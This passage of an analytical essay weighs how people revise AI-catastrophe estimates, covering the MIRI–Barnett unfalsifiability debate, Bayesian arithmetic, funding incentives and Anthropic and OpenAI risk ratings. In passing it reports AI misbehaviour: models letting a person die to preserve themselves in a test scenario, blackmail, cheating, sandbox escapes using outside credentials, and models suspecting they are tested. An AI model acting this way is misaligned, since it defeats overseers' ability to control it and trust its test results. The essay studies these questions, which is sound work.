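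A less flattering explanation for the lack of any visible change is that people on MIRI's side may have updated gradually and forgotten their earlier views. One participant on that side recalled predicting, in 2021 or 2022, that ethical questions would be no harder for language models than other questions, so GPT-4 did not surprise him. Another reader pointed out that GPT-3 had come out in 2020, so the participant may already have changed his mind by the time he made that prediction. Someone who revises a belief over fifteen years can easily forget ever holding the old one. He could then sincerely say that he had always expected the new evidence, and his critics would not see that he had revised his view.

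### The charge of unfalsifiability

In 2025 Barnett and colleagues, who run an AI company and so have a stake in the answer, extended the complaint from one argument to the whole theory. They point out that Yudkowsky and Soares's book claims AI trained with current methods will end up with alien goals. Companies have already trained a lot of AI this way. If the claim implies nothing about those systems and only concerns a future superintelligence, they argue, it is "functionally unfalsifiable".

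Barnett and colleagues also say that the theory "would most naturally predict" language models plotting to kill everyone. Millions of people use these models every day, in situations that the training data never covered, and rarely if ever catch one doing so. This argument is hard to reconcile with the charge that the theory is unfalsifiable. If the theory predicts plots and nobody finds any, it has failed a test, which an unfalsifiable theory can't do. Their position makes more sense as a choice for Yudkowsky and Soares, who can accept either that the theory made a prediction that failed or that it made none.

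Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that when an AI insists it is friendly, this is "just not very much evidence", because its makers trained it until it said so. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say the same of anybody. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, they say, but people eat the cookies unless they have a specific reason to suspect him. The comparison supports their argument less than they think. We trust the colleague because we know a great deal about people in offices, and because nobody has spent months rewarding him for seeming generous. We have no similar experience of superintelligent machines. They are right, though, that the mere possibility that an AI is pretending to be friendly isn't evidence that it is pretending.

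The book's appendix lists six kinds of misbehaviour as evidence of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues say that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are all too human, and so support the opposite theory. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of their essay thought this missed the point. He wrote that a single human who became superintelligent would also carry a high risk of disaster, because that person's preferences would differ from everyone else's, so learning that the drives are human would not be very reassuring.

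MIRI doesn't seem to have answered the essay. Several other people did, and one of their objections was that an argument can be sound without any experiment behind it. If a future machine would have a reason to deceive its trainers, that is worth worrying about even if no present machine can. This is a fair defence of worrying but a weaker defence of 95%, because an argument can't make its conclusion more certain than its premises, and the premises here are contested. Yudkowsky and Soares, for instance, argue from evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced creatures with many other interests. Barnett and colleagues respond that evolution could adjust only the genome, whereas training adjusts every connection in the network directly, which is more like bringing up a child. A commenter objected that developers make all those adjustments through one simple rule, which would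 easily fit in a strand of DNA, and that they choose the rule mostly by trial and error.

Another commenter discussed a prediction that MIRI got right, that AI systems would exploit loopholes in their instructions. Specialists knew about this behaviour before MIRI existed, though people sometimes credit Yudkowsky with foreseeing it. In a 1998 paper, researchers described rewarding a simulated cyclist for riding towards a target without penalising it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Since optimists who knew the field also expected AI systems to exploit loopholes, seeing more of this behaviour can't favour MIRI's theory over theirs.

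Some of MIRI's defenders use the same reasoning to argue that a theory is falsifiable only relative to a rival. If one engineer believes that a dam will burst when the reservoir is full and another believes that it will hold, both still expect it to hold at half full. When it does, the second engineer can't call the first one's theory unfalsifiable, because his own has passed only the same test. Likewise, if doom theorists and optimists both expect weak AI to behave well, good behaviour doesn't change the odds between their theories. The defenders add that MIRI's theory was falsifiable relative to the view that AI of this kind would never arrive.

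Opponents have replied that a theory permitting any colour of sky is harder to falsify than one predicting a green sky, so it deserves less credit when it fits the colour observed. This is a reason to prefer a precise theory to a vague one, but it doesn't favour optimists who are equally vague. "AI will turn out fine, with some problems along the way" also permits almost anything.

The defenders are right about the odds, but if nothing observed so far distinguishes the two theories, the observations should not have changed anyone's estimate. An estimate above 95% then has to come entirely from prior judgement and argument, and so does an estimate of 0.1%. Critics find this hardest to accept in MIRI's case because MIRI is so confident. An astronomer who knows that an asteroid will hit the Earth can also say where it will appear in the sky next month. Yudkowsky replies that endpoints can be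 easier to predict than the path to them. For example, you can be sure that a strong chess program will beat you without foreseeing any of its moves. That is a good example, but the confidence comes from thousands of games in which the program has already beaten people.

### Small decreases and rare large increases

Most of this would be easier to judge with numbers. Suppose that a weak AI system behaves well in a given test with probability 0.90 if catastrophe is coming and 0.95 if it isn't. A good result is then slightly more likely in the safe world, and a bad result is twice as likely in the doomed one (0.10 against 0.05). For a researcher who starts at 50%, Bayes' rule gives:

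After a good result: (0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 48.6%

After a bad result: (0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 66.7%

She expects a good result 92.5% of the time, and 0.925 × 48.6 + 0.075 × 66.7 comes to 50, so she is consistent. But a critic watching her would see her estimate barely fall after a success and rise sharply after a failure. The table shows how the estimates change as independent results accumulate, for her and for someone who starts at 95%.

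| Results | Starting at 50% | Starting at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| One good | 48.6% | 94.7% |
| One bad | 66.7% | 97.4% |
| Ten good | 36.8% | 91.7% |
| Nine good, one bad | 55.1% | 95.9% |
| Fifty good | 6.3% | 56.0% |

It takes about thirteen good results to cancel one bad one. Nine good results and one bad one should leave the researcher more worried than she was, because she expects one bad result in ten if catastrophe is coming. But the small decreases from good results add up, and after ten good results and no bad ones her estimate should be about 37%. If it is still 50%, she has either ignored the results or rejected one of the assumptions.

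She could reject the gap between 0.90 and 0.95 and argue that weak systems behave well 95% of the time in both worlds, because the trouble only starts once they are strong. Good results would then leave her estimate at 50%, as she wants. But bad results would also be equally likely in both worlds, at 5%, so she would have to give up blackmail and cheating as evidence. The remark that Carlsmith overheard in 2018 describes someone who wants to count arguments for concern but not arguments for comfort. Yudkowsky and Soares don't quite do this, because "not very much evidence" allows for a small decrease. But if the list in their appendix counts as evidence, they should make that small decrease each time a model behaves well.

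She could instead deny that the results are independent. If ten systems all behave well because their makers trained them all to please, the ten results might count as only three independent ones, which would take her to 46%, or even as just one. An AI that is hiding its goals will pass the tenth test as easily as the first. This is a strong reply, but again it applies to bad results too. The six kinds of misbehaviour in the appendix would take her from 50% to 98.5% if she counted them as independent. But two of the six are about Anthropic's Claude models and a third comes from a scenario that Anthropic constructed, so they aren't fully independent. They also weren't drawn at random. Yudkowsky and Soares picked them out of everything that language models had done, and the table only works for someone who counts the successes as well.

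Optimists face a similar problem. They would like to treat misbehaviour in a weak system as an ordinary fault that developers will patch, and not as evidence about catastrophe. But then the absence of misbehaviour isn't evidence either, and they can't appeal to the millions of people who use chatbots every day without harm. On the numbers above, a thousand independent good results would lower even a 95% estimate to practically zero, and no sensible optimist thinks that a thousand pleasant conversations have shown AI to be safe. So both sides have to accept that the results depend heavily on each other. Their remaining disagreement is roughly over how many independent tests there have been, and neither side seems to have published a figure.

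Each more capable generation of models is probably a partly new test, since pessimists expect trouble to grow with ability. The several generations released since GPT-4 have mostly done what their users wanted, although the 2026 attack on Hugging Face by AI agents was clearly a bad result. A person who held the probabilities in this example would have to weigh the mostly good behavior against the attack, and might reasonably end up with a higher or lower estimate than she started with.

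### What each side said would change its mind

Researchers who say in advance what would change their minds can't reinterpret the evidence so easily afterwards. MIRI doesn't seem to have published a list of observations that would lower its estimate. This matters outside MIRI too, because Soares is one of the five researchers whose change of mind would have most reassured the concerned forecasters in 2023. But people arguing under Barnett's post did name a few conditions.

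Vojta Kovarik, who thinks that Barnett misrepresented MIRI's position, gave the clearest condition for updating. He grants that current models already care about our preferences, but thinks the question was always whether powerful AI would care robustly, and go on caring when people make it work much harder towards a goal. He wrote under Barnett's post that he would update if developers could make language models that nobody can jailbreak (trick into ignoring their rules), without relying on separate filters that screen inputs and outputs. An outsider could check this condition. As of late 2026, no developer is known to have met it, so he has had no occasion to lower his estimate on those grounds.

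Barnett pressed Soares to predict something that humans can do and language models won't be able to do by, say, 2028. Soares proposed training a model only on text from before 1990, or otherwise removing everything that the alignment community has written, and asking it what a superintelligent machine should do. He did not expect it to come up with the idea, later proposed by Yudkowsky and others, of pointing the machine at what people would want if they thought about it carefully. Nobody seems to have published the result of such a test. Even a success would have a limited effect, because Soares said in advance that it would show some capacity for deep and original thought but would not generally mean that the AI could solve the problem.

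There has been more progress on a third condition. One of MIRI's defenders wrote that for GPT-4 to justify a lot more optimism, somebody would need a specific way to use it to "crack open part of the alignment problem". A critic suggested making AI systems think out loud in ordinary language, so that people could read their reasoning. MIRI had shown interest in this idea through its Visible Thoughts Project, but the defender doubted that it would solve a major part of the problem. Leading models now normally write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers read it for signs of bad intentions. The written reasoning may not match the process that produces the answer, so its value is open to dispute. Still, of the reassuring developments that people discussed in 2023, this one has most clearly happened, and MIRI has published no revision that credits it.

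On the optimists' side, Barnett offered to bet against anyone who thought that near-future AI systems would be worse than people at telling good outcomes from bad. Nothing since 2023 suggests that he would have lost. His later essay with Erdil and Besiroglu at least implies a second test, since catching an ordinary AI planning to kill everyone would match what they say the theory predicts. No one has reported such a case. The closest is an invented scenario, already listed in the book's appendix, in which several models chose to let a person die to preserve themselves. Barnett and colleagues called the behaviours listed there rare and human-like, but didn't say how common such behaviour would have to become before they changed their minds.

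Two readers of the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the piece by Barnett and colleagues tried to settle their disagreement with a bet. Because a pessimist can't collect on a bet after human extinction, they proposed that the optimist pay $1,000 at once and the pessimist return twice that, adjusted for growth in world stock markets, at the end of 2034 if humanity was still around. The optimist put the chance of human extinction this century at far below 1%, and the chance that the pessimist would not pay him back at about 25%. They had not agreed on final terms by the spring of 2026.

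## Funders, prizes and the money on each side

Funders of AI safety work have twice offered far more than $1,000 to anyone who could change their minds about AI, and both times they published estimates beforehand.

### The Future Fund's prize

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced prizes for work that challenged its assumptions about AI. Nick Beckstead, who wrote the announcement, gave his own probabilities for three questions. The fund would pay $500,000 for an analysis that moved one of these probabilities to a set threshold, and $1.5 million for a much larger move on two of them. The table adds the size of each move in log-odds.

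| Question | Prize | Estimate | Lower threshold | Step down | Upper threshold | Step up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from loss of control, if someone develops AGI by 2070 | $500,000 | 15% | 7% | 0.85 | 35% | 1.12 |
| Same question | $1.5 million | 15% | 3% | 1.74 | 75% | 2.83 |
| AGI by 2043 | $500,000 | 20% | 10% | 0.81 | 45% | 1.19 |
| Same question | $1.5 million | 20% | 3% | 2.09 | 75% | 2.48 |
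| AGI by 2100 | $500,000 | 60% | 30% | 1.25 | None | – |

Where a prize had thresholds in both directions, the downward one required a smaller change. To win $500,000 on the catastrophe question, a sceptic needed evidence 2.3 times as likely if AGI won't bring catastrophe as if it will. Someone arguing for more alarm needed evidence 3.1 times as likely if it will as if it won't. For $1.5 million, the figures were 5.7 and 17. A consistent judge should also have expected to pay sceptics more often. If Beckstead had been certain of ending at either 3% or 75%, he would have had to think 3% five times as likely for the average to be 15%.

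Beckstead wrote that entrants could reasonably doubt whether funders who had spent tens of millions of dollars on the subject would admit to a mistake. So the forecasting company Good Judgment would choose a panel of superforecasters to review some of the entries. If the panel thought an entry had earned one of the largest prizes and the fund disagreed, the fund would still pay at least $200,000.

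Some readers doubted that anything would change the fund's mind. One listed outside reviews of the Open Philanthropy reports that Beckstead relied on. In one, the economist Dietrich Vollrath put the chance of explosive economic growth at "Like 0% low". Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, had nonetheless come away more confident in his thesis about AI. One of the reports' authors replied that some of these reviewers had complained about false precision, which is different from saying the estimates were too high.

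Another reader pointed out that thresholds encourage one-sided work, because an entrant with one good argument for higher risk and another for lower risk would do best to hide one of them. The reader suggested paying for every shift in proportion to its size in log-odds, so that the entrant would earn something for both arguments.

FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, before the deadline, and the Future Fund's staff resigned. Beckstead added a note that payment now seemed "very unlikely". The thresholds show what he was willing to promise sceptics, but the fund never had to decide whether any sceptic had won.

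### The Worldviews Contest

Open Philanthropy revived the idea in March 2023, offering $225,000 in prizes for six essays. According to its published rules, the judges were staff members, kept anonymous so that nobody could tailor an essay to one person's beliefs. Their estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe, if AGI is developed by 2070, ranged from about 5% to about 50%. Two thirds of an essay's score depended on how far it changed a judge's beliefs, and the rest on how well it clarified the concepts.

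One reader of *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* objected that judges from across the field would have been more credible. Jason Schukraft, who ran the contest, replied that he also worried about groupthink and that the staff had considered outside judges. He expected most entries to come from people who already shared Open Philanthropy's basic outlook.

The contest drew 135 entries. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, named these six winners.

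| Winner | Prize | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | $50,000 | Interest rates show that investors don't expect transformative AI within 30 years |
| Quintin Pope | $50,000 | Human evolution is no evidence that an AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its alignment |
| David Wheaton | $37,500 | AI that fakes good behaviour to protect hidden goals is less than 1% likely by default |
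| Zach Freitas-Groff | $37,500 | Comparable classes of past events can supply a starting estimate of the danger |
| Michael Cohen | $25,000 | AI that learns by imitating people is probably not an existential danger |
| Alex Bates | $25,000 | Allowing for uncertainty about each step of the argument gives a lower estimate |

The winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges. When a reader asked how much the entries had changed Open Philanthropy's views, Schukraft answered that he "wouldn't interpret these entries as collectively moving our views a ton". He said it was unsurprising that sceptics won, because the judges had been looking for the best challenges to their own outlook. He also warned that the judges disagreed with the conclusions of some entries they rewarded. They rewarded them because opponents can engage more easily with a clearly stated argument.

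The essays may not have justified a large revision of Open Philanthropy's estimates, though a critic could say that the funder paid for reassurance, praised it and then ignored it. The essay on interest rates assumes that people who expect AI to make them rich, or to kill them, will save less, which would push rates up. Rates were low, so either powerful AI isn't close or investors haven't noticed that it is. Several readers thought this argument had an obvious flaw, because they found it much more likely that investors hadn't noticed. Matthew Barnett, who is not a pessimist, added that investors who expected AI to lengthen their lives might save more, in which case rates needn't rise.

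Bates's essay drew a technical complaint about how it averaged experts' answers. It used the geometric mean of their odds. If two equally credible experts put the risk at 1% and 50%, that method gives 9.1%, while the ordinary average is 25.5%, so the choice of average lowers the estimate without any new evidence. The forecaster Jaime Sevilla defended the method, which has a good record on other questions, and thought the essay's real mistake was treating each expert's answers about successive steps as independent.

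The judges could have shown how much their estimates changed by giving them again after the contest. Open Philanthropy published the range of their estimates beforehand but doesn't seem to have published one afterwards.

### What the funding argument predicts

Critics usually leave the funding argument as a hint. Spelled out, it has four steps:

1. Donors pay for work on AI risk because they think the risk is high.
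2. Researchers in the field depend on those donors for grants and jobs.
3. A researcher who lowers her estimate therefore puts her income at risk, and one who raises it does not.
4. People demand more evidence before accepting a conclusion that would cost them money, or they accept it and keep quiet.

If all four steps are true, published estimates will fall less than the evidence warrants. The fourth step combines the kind of motivated reasoning seen in experiments on self-image with ordinary caution about one's job.

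The third step needs a qualification, because funding doesn't change with every percentage point. Beckstead set his thresholds at the estimates that would significantly change the Future Fund's thinking. A fall from 15% to 8% would not have reached one, so it should have cost his grantees little funding. A researcher has little financial reason to resist lowering an estimate from 15% to 10%, but good reason to resist lowering it to 1%.

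Donors and grantees also have different interests. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, expects to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to global health charities. If AI turned out to be safe, the foundation could spend its AI budget on malaria, but an institute that studies only AI takeover would probably have to close. Beckstead gave the donor's motive when he wrote that better answers could save the Future Fund from wasting hundreds of millions of dollars.

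The argument makes predictions that outsiders can check:

- Grants: funders will avoid research that might lower the estimate, or stop paying for it once it does.
- Hiring: organisations will turn away people with low estimates, and staff who lower theirs will lose their jobs.
- Publication: researchers will publish alarming results and hold back reassuring ones.

The prediction about grants is a poor fit for the record. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38%. Open Philanthropy had not specifically funded the tournament, but that December, after it had ended, Open Philanthropy recommended $6.3 million for the institute's future research. In 2023 it added a $75,000 prize for the tournament, whose results Schukraft called the "best recent challenge to our AI worldview". It also paid for the institute's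 eight-week debate between worried and sceptical forecasters, and recommended another $1,071,000 for a panel of AI experts who forecast the technology's progress and effects.

The foundation's actions under its new name are harder to interpret. In February 2026, Coefficient Giving updated its *Request for Proposals* for projects that use AI to improve forecasting, announcing that the Forecasting Fund was winding down and that it would probably fund fewer projects than planned. The fund has been inactive since 30 March. Coefficient Giving still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, including the one for its AI work.

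Nothing suggests that the fund was closed because of unwelcome estimates, and it had also paid for general forecasting tools unrelated to p(doom). But a forecaster who expects to find a low risk from AI may now have to ask for money from a team whose job is to reduce that risk. The accusers would have a stronger case if grants to sceptical forecasters now fell faster than grants to worried ones.

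The $6.3 million is about a sixth of the $36.6 million that Coefficient Giving awarded in 2025 to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI models that might deceive their developers. Donors who believe a danger is real will naturally spend more on preventing it than on checking whether it exists.

The evidence on hiring is mixed. Open Philanthropy employed people who put the risk at 5%, including Carlsmith when he wrote his report. It also promoted Alexander Berger, now its chief executive, who says he was at first sceptical of its focus on AI. He now thinks those early bets have turned out well. These cases don't test the argument properly, because someone who puts the risk at 5% still has ample reason to work on it. Nobody on the contest's panel had an estimate close to the superforecasters' 0.38%.

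Donors can also fill a profession with worried people without changing anyone's mind. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reports that Open Philanthropy's money helped pay more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a decade of such spending as the start of a talent pipeline into AI companies, universities and government. If funders favour applicants who share their concern, they create a selection effect, even if each fellow's opinion is honest.

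We have the least evidence about publication. In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a Washington researcher in AI and biosecurity complains that policymakers skipped the research on the question "Is there risk?". The researcher spoke anonymously "to avoid losing funding", so at least one person believed that expressing doubt had this risk, though we don't know whether a funder would have cut the money. By contrast, the Worldviews Contest paid people to publish their doubts, but a prize of $25,000 or $50,000 doesn't replace a salary for long.

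A fairer check would start with safety experiments that researchers announced before they had results, and count how many reassuring results went unpublished. Nobody seems to have done this for AI risk.

### Accusations of paid alarm

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) made his version of the charge by analogy with Prohibition. Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they thought alcohol harmful, while bootleggers supported it because it let them sell alcohol at a profit. SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes him calling the Baptists of AI "naive ideologues" and the bootleggers "cynical operators". The bootleggers end up with "regulatory capture, insulation from competition, the formation of a cartel". Regulatory capture means getting the government to write rules that favour one's own business. Disconnect quotes his phrase "paid to be doomers", and Silicon Republic's *A16z's Marc Andreessen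 speaks out against AI doomer cults* reports his description of a "cult" with "a not small number of wealthy donors", including, until recently, FTX's founder Sam Bankman-Fried.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, has done more than most accusers to trace the money. In *2023*, her Techdirt review of what she called the year of AI panic, she counted half a billion dollars from effective altruist organisations since 2014, most of it from Open Philanthropy. She described "a well-oiled 'x-risk' machine" and an "influence campaign". *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that her total had passed $1 billion by late 2025, and that she argued the groups were a "top down" movement rather than a grassroots one.

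Besides her argument about money, Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, objects to a documentary that gave Yudkowsky the same standing as the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. She thinks the evidence overwhelmingly favours one side and that the film hides this.

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was responding to a post in which Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote of "appropriate fears" about AI, according to Market Briefs. The following month Sacks criticized the donors, whom he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". He blamed "propaganda money" for the gap between China, where 83% of people thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, and the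 United States, where 39% did. He was still accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture in August 2026, after leaving the adviser role, according to Fortune (2026).

The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) describes a rebuttal from Dario Amodei and support from Hoffman, a well-known technology investor. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson told Roytburg that technology had drastically improved human life, that AI also brought unprecedented risks, and that political leaders of all kinds shared this view.

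Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, gave Roytburg a better answer to Sacks's polling. He said most people who dislike AI worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, and that these concerns "are not the ones the billionaires talk about". If donors had created the public's distrust by paying for warnings about extinction, extinction should be among the public's main worries. He also doubted that hundreds of separate groups were working to a common plan.

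Money can buy attention. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the campaign group ControlAI paid for a single YouTube collaboration that drew 1.6 million views. One organisation's own channel drew just over 8,000 views across all its videos in 2025 and 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* makes a similar complaint about a journalism fellowship whose largest donor is Open Philanthropy. These reports are good evidence about how warnings reach the public, but much weaker evidence about researchers' private estimates, since a donor can pay to broadcast a belief that people already held.

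The charge against Anthropic is different, because a company that sells AI can lose as well as gain from alarm about it. Rules that small rivals can't afford to follow might help Anthropic, but a halt to AI development would destroy most of its business. A company seeking regulatory capture therefore has a reason to describe the danger as serious enough to regulate but manageable by a responsible developer, and little reason to promote a p(doom) of 95%.

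### Money on the side of calm

Andreessen and Sacks both invest in technology companies. Disconnect replied that Andreessen was asking readers to trust a man who profits when AI companies become more valuable. Andreessen's firm also contributes to Leading the Future, a political fund whose other backers include OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, according to Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. Build American AI, a group connected to the fund, launched a $10 million campaign for a single national policy on AI, so both sides pay for publicity.

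The funding argument applies just as well to AI companies' staff, but in the opposite direction. Their salaries and shares are worth more if the public, regulators and investors think AI is safe enough to sell. An engineer who concludes that her employer's product may kill everyone has to give up her income, keep working on something she believes is terrible, or find a reason to think her work makes the outcome better. Keeping her estimate low is more comfortable, so she would demand more evidence before raising it. By the critics' four steps, their estimates would then fall readily and rise slowly.

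Barnett and colleagues run Mechanize, a company that sells services to AI developers, and they open their essay against MIRI by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world. If those critics are right, the three founders stand to lose both their business and their belief that they are doing something worthwhile. Mechanize has also sponsored a post about p(doom) by the writer Richard Hanania. Its advertisement in the post offers software engineers a base salary of $300,000 to $400,000 plus bonuses, calls AI alignment "perhaps the most important issue of our time" and invites people who want to help with it to apply.

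Salaries like these also weaken the original argument. A safety researcher who can program may be able to move to an AI company, perhaps for higher pay, if she stops believing in the danger. The people who would lose financially are mainly those whose skills are useful only if the danger is real, such as campaigners and specialists in the theory of AI takeover.

Many AI company employees say things that seem to go against their financial interest. According to Pirate Wires (2026), more than 1,200 people at OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement in July 2026 urging the White House to slow their companies down, shortly before planned share sales that should make many of them very rich. A slowdown could reduce the value of those shares. But signers risk little money if the government is unlikely to act, and a slowdown that also bound competitors might protect the leading companies. The statement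 is evidence that some employees speak out despite high pay, but it doesn't show how many colleagues kept quiet.

The two sources of money are also merging. TNW reports a projection that AI wealth will soon add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI and Anthropic go public. Some of it will probably pay for AI safety research. A researcher paid from that wealth could then shrink it if her warnings led governments to halt AI development. Coefficient Giving's money has come mostly from a Facebook fortune, and Berger told an interviewer that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

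### What a motive says about the risk

Suppose an adviser works for an organisation that raises money by warning about AI. She would issue a warning with probability 0.95 if catastrophe is coming, and with probability 0.90 if it isn't. A listener who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% should move only to 10.5% after hearing her warning, because her salary makes it very weak evidence. If he drops to 1% because of her salary, he is treating the warning as strong evidence of safety.

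If the same adviser says that the danger is small, the listener's estimate should fall from 10% to 5.3%, because she would rarely say so and is twice as likely to say it when it's true. Statements against a person's interest therefore deserve extra weight, whether they come from a reassured safety researcher or a frightened engineer. But it is hard to know what someone's interest is. For example, Andreessen would call a developer's warning self-serving, while the developer's shareholders might call it reckless.

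All this applies to claims that listeners have to take on trust. They can check an argument for themselves, and the quality of Pope's argument about evolution doesn't depend on whether it earned him $50,000 or nothing. But listeners can still be misled if money affects which arguments people look for.

Beliefs also influence where people work, so opinions could match salaries even if money never changed anyone's mind. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to find people whose income changed for reasons unrelated to AI risk.

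FTX's collapse in November 2022 removed a large source of AI safety money for reasons unrelated to AI risk. Some of its grantees must have put a p(doom) in writing before then, as must some people with other funders, and both groups later saw the same news about ChatGPT and GPT-4. If income had been keeping estimates high, grantees who lost their funding and found other work should have lowered theirs more than people with other funders did. Nobody seems to have published this comparison. The planned share sales at OpenAI and Anthropic will allow a test of the opposite effect, whether owning shares keeps estimates low, by comparing employees who have sold their shares with colleagues who still hold them. That test will need estimates recorded before the sales.

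## Risk ratings issued by AI developers

The companies in which those employees hold shares also publish their own risk ratings for each new model. OpenAI and Anthropic have issued enough ratings to show how each company revises its view. The ratings concern what current models could do, so they are not p(doom) estimates, and the companies express them in words, without probabilities.

Some risk ratings measure a model's capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe dangers, sets High and Critical levels for capabilities in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic has similar thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. These ratings are unlikely to fall from one flagship model to the next, because companies rarely release a flagship that is less capable than the last. Anthropic also rates the misalignment risk that remains once its safeguards are in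 place. That rating could fall if the safeguards improved or the models behaved better, so it is a fairer test of the claim that risk estimates rise more readily than they fall.

### Anthropic's rating for misalignment

The rating covers the risk that a model with access to important systems will take harmful actions nobody asked for. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gave the first rating, which was that the risk from the models then in use was "very low, but not fully negligible". The table also lists later ratings from Anthropic's risk reports and from its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models.

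| Date | Models | Risk from misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Those in use by summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
| June 2026 | Sonnet 5 | Very low, but higher than for previous Sonnet models |
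| July 2026 | Opus 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Mainly Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 | Low |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Low |
| September 2026 | Opus 5.5 | Low |
| November 2026 | Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | Low |

Greater capability probably explains the small increases before August. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, as riskier than earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 did the same for the most capable Sonnet so far. Anthropic gave its reasoning most plainly in the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, where it argued that Opus 5 should have the same rating as Fable 5 because it was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying tendencies.

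Greater ability doesn't explain the larger change, from "very low" to "low". Opus 5.5 is a better model than Opus 5 and has a worse rating, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 only repeated a rating from August. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had raised the rating then for models that included Mythos 5, which Anthropic had rated "very low" in June. The report also covered Model 2, which thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. However, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures", meaning the hacking incidents during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests.

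So Anthropic raised its estimate for a model that had not changed, because it had learned more about how its models behave. It has also had two good opportunities to respond to good news. One came in July, when Opus 5 scored better than any other Claude model on Anthropic's automated audit of behaviour. Its rating was already "very low", the lowest Anthropic has used in this series, so a fall in the estimate would not have changed the rating.

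The other opportunity to lower the rating came in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 test scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment the model is supposed to stay inside. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. If escapes from test environments justified a higher rating in August, a twelvefold drop in similar behavior should be some reason to lower it, but the rating stayed at "low".

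Anthropic had a reason to discount the result. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected a test, so their restraint in a test is weaker evidence of restraint elsewhere. The estimate may also have fallen without reaching "very low", since a two-word scale hides even more movement than Ord's rounding to the nearest factor of ten. Anthropic isn't known to have announced in advance which results would lower the rating. Doing so would make the next case easier to judge.

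### Weapons and hacking

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known kind of chemical or biological weapon. CB-2 covers models that could substitute for the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind.

Anthropic treated models as CB-1 before it was sure that they were. In July it wrote that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model reaches CB-1, but that Opus 5 was more capable than Sonnet 4.6, which it had already treated as CB-1 as a precaution. In September it judged that Mythos 5.1 does have CB-1 capabilities. Three weeks later it wrote only that it would "treat" Opus 5.5 as CB-1, though the difference in wording may not mean much. It has concluded each time that its models fall short of CB-2, with some uncertainty for Mythos 5.1.

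The rated risk from known weapons also rose for a reason unrelated to new models. According to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), a Russian news report, the filters that block help with biological weapons were off for eleven months on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. About 50,000 contractors had 133 million conversations there. Anthropic searched these conversations with another Claude model and found no clear malicious use. It had overlooked the platforms in its February risk report, and ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's assessment of this danger worsened in hindsight. Like Carlsmith's revision, the change partly corrected an old mistake.

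OpenAI's ratings have followed its models' abilities more closely. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can operate a computer, as High in biology. It called this a precaution because it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. Particle News reports that OpenAI's models solved 27% of an internal set of hacking challenges in August 2025 and 76% in November. In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution.

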